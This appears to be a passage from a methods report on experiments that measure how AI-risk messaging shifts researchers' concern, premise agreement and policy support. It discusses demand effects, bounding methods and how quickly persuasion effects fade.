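People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included people who work on it for a living, so the link between familiarity and concern doesn't show that teaching the concepts would raise concern. AI Impacts found a much weaker pattern in 2023. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median answer of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave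 similar or somewhat higher numbers. The two surveys used different measures, and many people may answer 5% when they have no settled view. On present evidence, familiarity is worth recording before the message, to see whether newcomers respond differently, but it isn't a substitute for measuring agreement.

### Different questions before and after

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured several attitudes in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment mainly designed to test whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms. They recruited US adults online between January and May 2026, randomly assigned each to one of five reading packets, and analysed 815 responses. Four packets explained language models or recommendation systems in a neutral tone, with or without human-like language. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained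 excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms from AI, and 97 of the 815 respondents read it.

Everyone answered five groups of questions before and after reading:

| Question group | Nearest outcome | Items before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible when AI causes harm | None of the three | Different |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | Premise agreement | Different |
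| Whether AI will replace human workers | Premise agreement, for a different argument | Same |
| How well safety testing can prevent harm | Premise agreement | Different |
| Whether AI is good or bad for society overall | Stated concern | A single question |

The Doomsday texts substantially changed participants' views, while human-like language made little or no difference. The Doomsday texts also made participants describe AI in more human terms when they wrote about a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. This writing task is a clever addition because participants had no obvious reason to think it measured their opinion of AI risk.

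Using different items before and after keeps people from repeating an answer they remember, but one set may be easier to agree with than the other. Suppose that readers whose views haven't changed would average 3.0 on the first set of questions about control and 3.4 on the second. A before-and-after comparison would then show a rise of 0.4 points even if the text had no effect. The experimenter can correct for this by comparing the Doomsday readers with those who read the neutral packets. If the neutral readers' scores rise by 0.4 and the Doomsday readers' by 0.9, the treatment effect is 0.5. Giving half of each arm the two sets in reverse order would also work.

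A less visible problem is that the groups left in the analysis may differ in education or in how carefully they read. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a comprehension test about the packet. This removed 3 of 100 Doomsday readers but 38 of the 200 people who read about language models without human-like wording, perhaps because the warnings were easier to follow. Testing attention before people see their assigned text would avoid this problem.

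The results suggest that a single sitting can shift several beliefs about AI among American adults. Researchers may well be harder to persuade, because they have heard more of the counterarguments and because a packet of news excerpts resembles the material that conference authors criticised in the earlier pilot.

### Support for a policy

Policy support is an attractive measure because it sounds closer to a decision, but the result depends on the rule that the item describes. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 582 AI researchers answered questions about what governments should do about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can feel and perceive. About two thirds disagreed with a ban, and 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. They were split on regulating immediately, with 41% in favour and 40% against. An advocate could truthfully describe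 this group as for or against regulation, depending on which item they cited.

Support can also rise for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers' answers with earlier surveys of the British public and found that both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A reader who finishes an essay about extinction thinking mainly of cybercrime may still support compulsory testing of AI models. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that 68% of researchers and 85% of the public agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now. The survey item didn't specify the risks or who faced them, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't show whether respondents were motivated by concern for people, concern for AI systems or general caution.

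Politics also influences policy support. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, town and city officials in each of 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats thought the government should regulate it, compared with 68% of Republicans. Among all the officials, support for individual policies ranged from 80% for stricter data privacy rules to 24% for a universal basic income. A message could raise someone's support for a rule without changing their view of AI, by presenting the rule in terms that suit their politics.

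Researchers also weigh benefits differently from the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of British adults. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public surveys dated from 2023. Still, a member of the public may see a proposal as a precaution with little downside, while a researcher may think it would sacrifice valuable benefits. Experiments on the public are therefore a doubtful guide to which policies researchers would back.

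*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gives the clearest evidence that details matter to researchers. In its vignette experiment, which used short imagined scenarios, removing the safeguards from a project cut researchers' support by 32 percentage points. With about 180 researchers in each arm, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the imagined model supposedly had subjective experience, and some researchers may have objected to the missing safeguards for the model's sake. The result therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much researchers care about safeguards against loss of control.

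Policy questions in a messaging experiment should describe a specific policy. If an item asks only about "support for AI regulation", each reader has to imagine her own law, and a message could change which law she imagines. An item that specifies who must test which models, and what happens if a model fails, makes this less likely. It would also help to ask about two or three proposals of different severity, because nearly everyone may support the mildest and almost no one the harshest.

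### When only concern rises

In the hypothetical trial of 800 conference authors, the message raised concern by 0.30 SD. Suppose that the experimenter also averaged six premise items and asked about compulsory outside testing of new AI models, and found effects of 0.02 SD and 0.03 SD. With 400 authors in each arm, the standard error of each effect is about

√(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.07 SD.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.16 to 0.44 SD for concern, −0.12 to 0.16 SD for premise agreement, and −0.11 to 0.17 SD for policy support. So "flat" means that any effect on premise agreement or policy support was probably small, but not necessarily zero. The effect on policy support could still be 0.15 SD, the size of the effect that a conversation with an AI model had on petitions among British adults.

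The message may have frightened people without convincing them. It may have brought a disturbing possibility to mind, and they reported how that felt. Adding an active control text, such as a neutral article about advanced AI, would test this explanation.

But the authors may have changed their minds about something the experimenter didn't ask about. If the essay persuaded them that AGI will arrive in ten years instead of forty, and all six items concerned goals and off switches, the premise score would not reflect that. Averaging can also hide a change. If one item rises by 0.3 points and the other five don't change, the average rises by only 0.05. Looking at each item separately, and asking authors to write a sentence about what most affected their answer, would reveal both kinds of change with little extra work.

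Policy support could stay flat because most authors may have supported testing already, or because some became more worried but doubted that the policy would help. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. An author who thinks like this would show no change on the policy item but might be an excellent recruit for safety research. Asking both "would this rule reduce the risk?" and "do you support it?" would identify such authors.

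The least favorable explanation is a demand effect, in which the authors gave the answer they thought was wanted and their beliefs did not change. After a warning about AI, the desired answer to "how concerned are you?" is obvious, but the desired answer to a question about whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI is much harder to guess. Politeness alone could therefore raise reported concern without changing the other two outcomes.

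## How much do demand effects inflate ratings taken right after a message?

In online experiments, mostly on American adults, participants who were told which answer the experimenter expected moved towards it only slightly. If AI researchers respond in the same way, demand effects could account for part, but probably not all, of the 0.30 SD rise in concern in the hypothetical trial. Researchers may respond differently, though, because conference authors can easily guess why someone has sent them an essay about human extinction, and they may know the sender.

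### What else can change an answer

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) distinguishes demand effects from social desirability, which leads people to give answers that sound good, whether or not the experimenter wants those answers. A researcher might report concern about catastrophic risks because responsible scientists are supposed to be concerned, even if she thought the company running the survey hoped to find no concern.

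Participants may also repeat an earlier answer to avoid looking fickle, which hides a real change. And sometimes a message really does persuade people, but not for long. Suppose that an author's private level of concern is 4 out of 7 before she reads an essay:

| Influence | Private view after reading | Answer right after reading | Answer to an unrelated survey that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | 4 | 5 | 4 |
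| Social desirability | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Brief persuasion | 5, then 4 a month later | 5 | 5 |

The answer right after reading is 5 in three of the four cases, so it can't be used to distinguish those three. Social desirability would probably have raised her answer before the essay too, and if so, it would add little to the measured change. Brief persuasion is a real effect of the message, even if it is of little use to a field-builder.

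### Why only the difference between arms matters

Demand effects don't bias a treatment effect if they are equally large in both arms, because they disappear when the experimenter subtracts one average from the other:

measured effect = true effect + (demand effect in the message arm − demand effect in the control arm).

In the hypothetical trial, concern was 0.45 points higher in the message arm. If politeness added 0.2 points to both averages, that estimate would still be correct. If politeness added 0.3 points in the message arm and 0.1 in the control arm, the true effect would be only 0.25 points, or 0.17 SD. Random assignment can't prevent this, because only participants in the message arm can tell from the message which answer its sender would like.

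The bias can also run the other way. A World Bank blog post on demand effects mentions a cash-transfer programme in which participants over-reported school attendance, with the control group doing so more than the treatment group. A similar pattern in a messaging experiment would make the message look weaker than it was.

### Hinting at the answer the experimenter wants

Nobody can observe how a participant would have answered without any wish to please. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, get around this by creating demand on purpose and measuring how far it moves people. Their method has four steps:

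1. Within each arm, tell some randomly chosen participants that you expect higher answers than normal, and tell others that you expect lower ones.
2. Calculate the average answer for each group. The gap between the two groups in an arm shows how sensitive that arm is to demand.
3. Assume that these open hints are at least as strong as whatever participants would have picked up by themselves. The average answer free of demand then lies somewhere between the two groups' averages.
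4. To get the lowest plausible treatment effect, take the message group that heard "lower" and subtract the control group that heard "higher". For the highest plausible effect, take the message group that heard "higher" and subtract the control group that heard "lower".

De Quidt and co-authors ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. Roughly 16,000 came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from a panel representative of the US population. Each participant did one of 11 standard tasks, such as dividing a dollar with a stranger, choosing how much to invest in a risky project, or pressing two keys for ten minutes.

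Participants given the weak hint read that the experimenters expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 SD, ranging from about zero for unpaid key-pressing to 0.29 SD for deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them. In most tasks, de Quidt and colleagues could not distinguish the gap from zero.

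In the strong version, experimenters asked participants outright, saying "You will do us a favor if you give more", or "less". The two requests produced responses about 0.6 SD apart on average, and as much as 1.06 SD apart in one task.

In the key-pressing task, paying people by results made them work harder. The bounds on this treatment effect were 0.67 to 0.75 SD with weak hints and much wider with strong hints, at 0.23 to 1.21 SD, but even those excluded zero.

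### Bounds for the hypothetical trial

The averages, 0.13 and 0.6 SD, are each the full gap between answers given under opposite hints in a single arm. The bounds on a treatment effect combine the gaps from both arms, so they are twice as wide as either gap. The table applies these bounds to the hypothetical trial, where one SD is 1.5 points, on the assumption that hints move answers equally far up and down, and equally far in both arms.

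| Hint | Control arm: "lower" / "higher" | Message arm: "lower" / "higher" | Bounds on the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.45 | 0.30 SD (the estimate) |
| Weak | 3.90 / 4.10 | 4.35 / 4.55 | 0.17 to 0.43 SD |
| Strong | 3.55 / 4.45 | 4.00 / 4.90 | −0.30 to 0.90 SD |

With weak hints, more than half of the measured effect remains even in the worst case, but with strong hints the true effect could be anything from a substantial fall in concern to a very large rise.

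The lower bounds assume that politeness raises answers in the message arm and lowers them in the control arm. But readers of a neutral control text may not know which answer the experimenter wants. If they don't, the control average of 4.00 needs no correction, and the range is about 0.24 to 0.37 SD for weak hints and 0 to 0.60 SD for strong ones.

The assumption that both arms are equally sensitive may also be wrong. In the key-pressing task, the strong hints shifted unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as participants who earned money for each press. An essay that leaves some readers unsure what they think could similarly make them more responsive to hints than readers of the control text.

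How much demand effects inflate ratings depends mostly on whether taking part in the trial feels more like hearing what a researcher expects or like being asked for a favour. De Quidt and co-authors think that weak hints are already more informative than the signals in a typical study. This seems right for an anonymous online survey. But an essay urging readers to take extinction seriously, sent by an organisation set up to spread that view, may well be closer to a request.

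### Telling participants the hypothesis

The 11 tasks involved effort and small sums of money, but messaging experiments mostly measure opinions. Mummolo and Peterson tested opinions more directly. They repeated five well-known political science designs in surveys of more than 12,000 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk and a commercial survey company. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and the treatment version of the article emphasised the group's right to free speech. Some participants also learned in advance what the experimenters expected to find.

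Mummolo and Peterson compared the treatment effect among people who knew the hypothesis with the effect among people who didn't. Politeness that is equal in both arms cancels out, so this comparison measures the part of demand that causes bias. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the effect. Adding a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis changed the effect in some experiments, but not when the experiments were taken together.

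Some of this robustness may come from inattention. Only 33% of participants who were told nothing about the hypothesis could pick it from a list of six or seven, and many who had read it still couldn't. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative panel, attentive participants responded more to hints than inattentive ones. Researchers who read an essay closely might therefore be more susceptible to demand effects.

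In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to produce wrong results in experiments with undergraduates and two online populations. As a favour, they asked participants on one side of a comparison to give higher answers and those on the other side to give lower ones. In the three comparisons known to show a real effect, demand never eliminated or reversed it. In the fourth, where the expected effect was zero, demand created a false effect in the larger online samples.

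Field found no statistically significant effect of warnings on AI experts, so the true effect of an AI risk essay on researchers could easily be close to zero. If it is, the entire measured effect could come from participants in the message arm giving slightly higher ratings out of politeness.

Recent reviews are fairly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, judge that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, supports this view. But Vesterlund, in *Experimenter Demand Effects*, notes that the vast majority of published economics experiments already follow practices meant to suppress demand effects, which probably helps explain why studies find so little evidence of them.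 An outreach organisation that ignores those practices can't assume its results are equally free of demand effects.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking a question before the message encourages people to stick to their first answer, which would shrink the measured effect. It also shows them what the experimenter is measuring. Haaland and colleagues warn that this could increase demand effects, which would inflate the estimate.

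*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs that repeat the question with designs that ask it once. Its preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that across six studies, repeating the question made estimates much more precise and introduced "little to no bias". *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) partly replicated this work using six classic political science experiments and 13,163 US adults. It again found minimal bias, though treatment effects were slightly smaller when people had already answered the question. On this evidence, people sticking to their earlier answers is a somewhat bigger concern than repetition adding to demand effects.

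The gain in precision is valuable when participants are scarce. If authors' answers before and after the text had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer would cut the standard error in the hypothetical trial from 0.07 to about 0.04 SD. Matching that precision without a first answer would require more than 2,200 authors instead of 800. A slight loss of effect seems worth accepting for this. These findings don't support running a study with no control arm, because Clifford and colleagues studied whether the extra question distorts a comparison between arms.

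### Researchers who know the organiser

Participants who were told Mummolo and Peterson's hypotheses mostly answered as they would have anyway, so being able to guess a study's purpose isn't enough to distort their answers. It matters more that researchers may have reasons to care what the organiser thinks. The World Bank post points out that de Quidt and co-authors' participants played for trivial stakes, never met the experimenters and expected no future dealings with them. It contrasts them with people in development programmes, who may have received life-changing amounts of money and may think their answers affect future eligibility. In one business plan competition, firms that had received support over-reported their employment to the government.

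A machine learning researcher could be in either position. A researcher who answers an anonymous survey from a university she has never visited resembles an online participant. One who has had a long call with a field-building organisation, liked the person she spoke to and might apply for its funding next year is more like the owner of one of those firms. Experimenters should not average the two cases together.

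Some researchers may want to disappoint the organiser instead. De Quidt and co-authors looked for such people by having participants do a task twice and asking them for a favour the second time. About 65% complied, 30% didn't change their choice and 5% did the opposite. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, 23 of the 513 people asked to choose a higher number chose a lower one, and their choices fell a long way, by 0.4 SD in one game and 0.6 SD in the other.

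A researcher who regards extinction talk as hype has a reason to mark "not at all concerned" after an essay that tries to alarm her, whereas online workers had no particular reason to defy a request about a dollar. Suppose that in the message arm 40% of researchers raise their answer by half a point to be helpful and 20% lower theirs by half a point in irritation. The average demand effect would be only 0.1 points, or 0.07 SD, even though 60% of the answers misstate the respondent's view. If more researchers were irritated than helpful, the trial would underestimate the message's effect.

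The bounding method still works with a few defiers, but fails if they outweigh the people who comply. This is a good reason to try the method on AI researchers before relying on results from Mechanical Turk.

### A talk at Harvard and a three-minute reading

The average risk estimate rose by about six points after the Harvard talk. The study had no control arm to cancel out any pressure to please the speaker, Soares, who also co-authored the survey.

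Attendees chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. A move from one range to the next in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. If one attendee in ten moved up one such step out of politeness, that would account for two of the six points.

Kestin and Soares found that attendees who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them (rank correlation 0.29). This is some evidence that people really updated, but someone who wanted to show that the talk had gone well could also have raised both answers.

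The changes differed by prior familiarity. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments moved up and none moved down, while none of the 10 self-described experts moved up and two moved down. The newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have had weaker views and been readier to adopt the speaker's. The experts may have had better counterarguments or been less eager to please. Attendees also rated their familiarity only after the event, so their reaction to the talk could have affected how expert they claimed to be. Only two experts changed their answers, too few to conclude much from the fact that they moved down.

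The outreach pilot has a more basic problem because it asked readers to judge how the text had affected them. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson recruited 80 Americans through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and 20 friends and family members. Each read one of four texts about AI risk and then answered "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI" by choosing "less concerned", "no change", or "slightly", "moderately" or "much more concerned". The 79% who reported increased concern chose one of the three "more" options, while 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned.

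Someone who ticked a box at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern. Participants also had to judge how much the reading had affected them, which is hard to know. About a third of those who reported more concern chose "slightly", which is an easy answer to give out of politeness.

Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so any demand effect common to all of them would cancel out in a comparison between texts. The differences between texts were not statistically significant. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and an explanation of why AI systems might seek resources scored lowest, at 1.24. The 79% figure describes all four texts together, with no comparison to remove demand effects. Wilson treats it as confirmation that concern is highly tractable, but the design can't support that conclusion.

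Asking people directly whether they changed their minds can still be useful if the control arm gets the same question. Suppose 79% of people who read a warning say they are more concerned, as do 45% of people who read an article about AI and music. The treatment effect on this answer is then 34 percentage points. The answer options should include as many degrees of "less concerned" as of "more concerned".

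### Reducing demand effects

An experimenter can make the organiser's hopes less obvious. Participants would find it harder to guess the desired answer if a university department invited them to a study of "how researchers respond to writing about AI" than if an AI safety charity did. However, the essay itself can still reveal those hopes, and researchers can look up whoever wrote to them. Concealing an advocacy group's involvement would also be a poor way to build trust with the people it hopes to recruit. An honest solution is to have an independent team run the study and choose the questions.

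A well-chosen active control text can help equalise demand between the arms. An essay that argues just as earnestly that AI systems discriminate against job applicants would also make readers think the organiser wants them to worry about AI, so they would feel some of the same pressure when rating their concern. But the essay might actually raise their concern, which would make the extinction message look weaker than it is. Using both a neutral control text and one that is alarming about another topic would show how much the choice of control matters, but would require more participants.

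Hints can measure the remaining demand. If the 800 authors in the hypothetical trial were split into four groups of 200, the lower bound would have a standard error of about 0.10 SD, so a bound of 0.17 SD would not be clearly above zero. De Quidt and co-authors suggest a version that needs fewer participants, in which people answer a key question normally and then again at the end of the survey with a hint. In their data, this gave similar results to giving the hints to separate groups. Their wording is truthful, since people who are told that the experimenters expect high answers do tend to give higher ones. But the bounds are valid only if the hint is stronger than the demand already present, and a polite one-sentence hint may be weaker than the demand created by a ten-page warning. Researchers who assume that psychologists always hide their real purpose may also ignore the hint.

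Participants who answer anonymously can't personally impress anyone with their answers. In experiments on giving money to strangers, greater anonymity reduced generosity in some studies and had little effect in others. Anonymity doesn't remove the wish to help a study succeed, and the Harvard survey was anonymous too. Among researchers, a job title, a country and a subfield may be enough to identify someone, so an experimenter who promises anonymity should collect few such details. Full anonymity also prevents experimenters from linking answers to later actions, unless participants create a private code.

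The obfuscated follow-up is the most direct way to deal with demand effects that differ between arms. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a later survey of the same people that looks like an independent study, with a different consent form and layout. For conference authors, it might come from another university and ask about peer review, computing budgets and research priorities, with the AI risk question somewhere in the middle. Neither arm has just read a message, so both should have the same idea, if any, of what the new experimenters want. If the message arm still reports more concern, a wish to please the experimenters is unlikely to explain it.

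This works only if participants don't connect the two surveys. Online panel members receive many unrelated questionnaires, but a researcher who gets two in a month that both mention AI risk may well suspect a link, and she can discuss them with a colleague. The experimenter also has to hide the connection from people whose trust may matter later, so an ethics board should approve the plan and participants should get an explanation afterwards. Many will not answer a second survey. If the effect is smaller the second time, some of the drop may come from forgetting instead of politeness.

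## How quickly do the effects of a message fade?

Effects on opinion usually shrink within days or weeks, but by very different amounts. Television ads for a governor had no measurable effect on Texas voters a week later, while a three-minute video about immigration kept more than half of its effect for five weeks. Neither study tested AI researchers, and no published AI risk experiment seems to have compared its message and control groups again at a later date. Field-builders therefore have to estimate how long a researcher's concern will last from studies of other messages and other people.

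### The persistence ratio and the half-life

The persistence ratio is the treatment effect at a later date divided by the treatment effect right after the message. If a message raises concern by 0.30 SD at first and by 0.12 SD after 30 days, the ratio is

0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 40%.

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, argues for measuring persistence as the follow-up effect divided by the initial effect. Many studies instead call an effect persistent if it is still statistically significant at the follow-up. In one example from the paper, a message raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half of the participants returned, so the later estimate was not significantly different from zero or from 0.71. Saying that the effect "did not persist" would hide the best estimate, that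 58% of it remained.

The ratio of the later effect to the first effect is imprecise when the first effect is small. In the hypothetical trial of 800 conference authors, even if everyone came back, the ratio of 40% would have a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 80%.

The half-life is the time an effect takes to fall to half its size. To calculate it from a single follow-up, the experimenter has to assume a curve, usually an exponential one, in which the effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size every day. If R is the persistence ratio after t days, then

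half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/R).

For a ratio of 40% after 30 days, this gives about 23 days.

### When an exponential curve is a poor description

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,567 Mechanical Turk workers to read one of five libertarian opinion pieces or nothing. They asked participants about all five issues immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. On average, 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30 days. An exponential curve through the 10-day result has a half-life of about 11 days and would predict only 14% remaining after 30 days.

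The effect dropped quickly and then almost stopped falling. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an opinion piece brings certain considerations to mind for a while and also gives readers information that they keep. An exponential curve has a single rate of decline and always heads towards zero, so it can't describe this mixture of temporary and lasting effects.

The choice of curve also matters a great deal in *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013), which compared the timing of television ads in the 2000 US presidential campaign with the voting intentions of about 12,000 people interviewed on different days. An exponential curve put the half-life of the ads' effect at 11 days. A power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens, put it at 2 days and fitted slightly better. But in state and congressional races in 2006, where ad effects disappeared within about five days, the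 exponential curve fitted at least as well as the others. The exponential curve seems to work when nearly all of an effect is short-lived, but not when part of it lasts.

A half-life calculated from only one follow-up adds no information to the ratio and depends on an untested assumption. Experimenters should report the ratio and the delay, and calculate a half-life only as a rough aid to planning.

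### What later measurements have found

The effects of the Texas ads faded fastest. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomized when Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign started its television ads in different media markets, and how many it ran. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the ads improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired, but the effect the following week was −0.17 points.

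The effects of opinion pieces lasted longer, including among readers who knew the subject. Coppock and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 2,200 political and policy professionals, among them journalists, legislative staff, think tank scholars and law professors. The initial effects were smaller than among Mechanical Turk participants, ranging from 0.10 to 0.57 SD, but about half remained after ten days. These professionals are probably the closest available comparison to AI researchers, because they hold informed opinions and received their invitations by email.

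Studies of conversations with AI models differ widely in how much of the persuasive effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked with a model that argued for a position on a British political issue, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 people through Prolific and tested arguments for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge residents. A chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57% remained.

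*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the less encouraging result that the AI had kept 14% of its effect on attitudes at a follow-up in September 2026. In another of its experiments, AI models and professional fundraisers asked people to donate to Save the Children, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an earlier test on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. One week after a conversation, the effect on which party they preferred was only 0.8%.

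At the other extreme, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had an AI model discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. The researchers thought earlier attempts to correct such beliefs might have failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the researchers report that the effect lasted at least two months. They have since posted a data archive labelled as a correction, so anyone using the exact figures should check the corrected version.

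| Source | People and message | Delay | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PAL, on the Texas experiment | Texas voters; television ads | 1 week | None detectable |
| Coppock and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers; opinion pieces | 10 and 30 days | 52% and 50% |
| Coppock and colleagues | US policy professionals; opinion pieces | 10 days | About half |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK adults; AI conversation | 1 month | 36–42% |
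| Chen and colleagues | Prolific participants; chatbot or video | 5 weeks | 57% or 56% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy believers; AI conversation | 2 months | Effect still present |

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, notes that nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions only right after the interaction. It cites one exception, in which an important part of a shift in candidate preference lasted at least a month. Researchers may be more likely to pay for a follow-up when the first effect was large, so the table could give too favourable a picture of messages in general.

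### Why some effects last longer

The best-supported explanation for why some effects last longer than others is that some messages give people new information. Coppock collected 18 experiments, 15 on Mechanical Turk and three on a nationally representative US panel, and measured each effect again after about ten days. Overall, 44% of the original effect remained. Coppock had sorted the experiments by how long their effects should last, predicting that effects would fade quickly when a message only drew attention to something people already knew and would last when it supplied new facts.

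| Coppock's prediction | Effect remaining after 10 days | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persistence | 18% | Telling people what most economists think (15%) |
| Moderate persistence | 34% | Presenting gun control as a matter of safety or rights (none) |
| Strong persistence | 58% | Research on whether the death penalty deters crime (93%) |

The pattern fits the theory, but Coppock registered predictions in advance for only ten of the experiments, none of them among the five in the "strong" group. Coppock also made at least one of the predictions for that group knowing that an earlier study had found a lasting effect. The case for information is therefore weaker than the ordering suggests.

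The result for economists is still relevant to AI risk messaging because a common message is that many AI experts are worried. If that message works like the economists' consensus, it may raise concern on the day but have little lasting effect. An essay that explains why an off switch might fail gives readers an argument they can remember and reuse. An experiment could compare how long the effects last by assigning researchers to one message or the other and asking about their concern a month later.

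The length of engagement seems to affect persistence less than one might expect. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average and the opinion pieces took Mechanical Turk workers two to four minutes, yet the opinion pieces kept a larger share of their effect at 30 days. Those studies differ in too many ways to settle the question. Chen and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they also assigned some participants to a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college. The video's persistence ratio was 56%, almost the same as the chatbot's.

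How long a message's effect lasts may depend more on how hard people think about it than on how long they spend on it. Hill and colleagues describe an online experiment about urban growth in which strong arguments had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among the few participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking. People who think a message through may update their overall opinion as they read, and keep that opinion after forgetting the details. Others answer from what they can recall, so their answers change back as they forget the message. Researchers might be more likely to think a message through, at least when they read something in their own field, but nobody has checked.

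Competing messages could explain why the effects of political ads fade quickly. A voter who sees an ad for one candidate will soon see news and ads about the others, while someone who reads about a government's record on railway spending may not hear the other side for months. AI researchers may hear competing messages from their colleagues. A researcher who is worried after reading an essay may return to her old view by the afternoon if she mentions it to three sceptical colleagues at lunch.

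**Prior knowledge** tends to make the initial effect smaller, as it did among the policy professionals, but it doesn't clearly make the effect fade faster. In Hill and colleagues' data on the presidential race, ads had large but brief effects on the least educated voters, smaller but longer-lasting effects on moderately educated voters, and very little effect on the most educated. Coppock also found essentially no relationship between the size of an effect and the share of it that lasted. A small initial effect among researchers would therefore not be a reason to expect the effect to vanish.

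Repeating a message can slow the fading of its effect for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate change messages with 2,588 participants, compared one message with three and found that repetition raised the share of the effect remaining after a week from 32% to 83%. But three messages didn't persuade people more than one in absolute terms, and after eight weeks the advantage had gone, with 6–8% of people still persuaded. The share remaining can be high even when the first effect was modest, so experimenters should always report the size of the later effect as well.

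### Forgetting or politeness?

Suppose the experimenter in the hypothetical trial surveys the authors again after 30 days, using a survey that appears unrelated to the first, and finds that the effect on concern has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12 SD. If the whole first effect was real, 40% of it remains and its half-life is about 23 days.

But some of the first effect may have been a demand effect. Suppose that politeness contributed 0.13 SD, the average gap that de Quidt and co-authors produced with weak hints, and that it played no part in the later survey. The real effect then fell only from 0.17 to 0.12 SD:

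0.12 ÷ 0.17 = 71%,

which corresponds to a half-life of about 60 days. On this account the message persuaded authors less than it seemed to at first, but what it achieved was more durable.

A single follow-up can't separate the two accounts, because the experimenter has two measurements and three unknowns: the real effect at the start, the demand effect and the rate of fading. Many combinations fit the measurements. For example, if the demand effect was 0.18 SD, the real effect was 0.12 SD at the start and hasn't faded.

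| Day | All of the first effect was real | 0.13 SD of it was demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (organiser's survey) | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 1 (unrelated survey) | 0.29 SD | 0.17 SD |
| 10 (unrelated survey) | 0.22 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 30 (unrelated survey) | 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| 60 (unrelated survey) | 0.05 SD | 0.08 SD |

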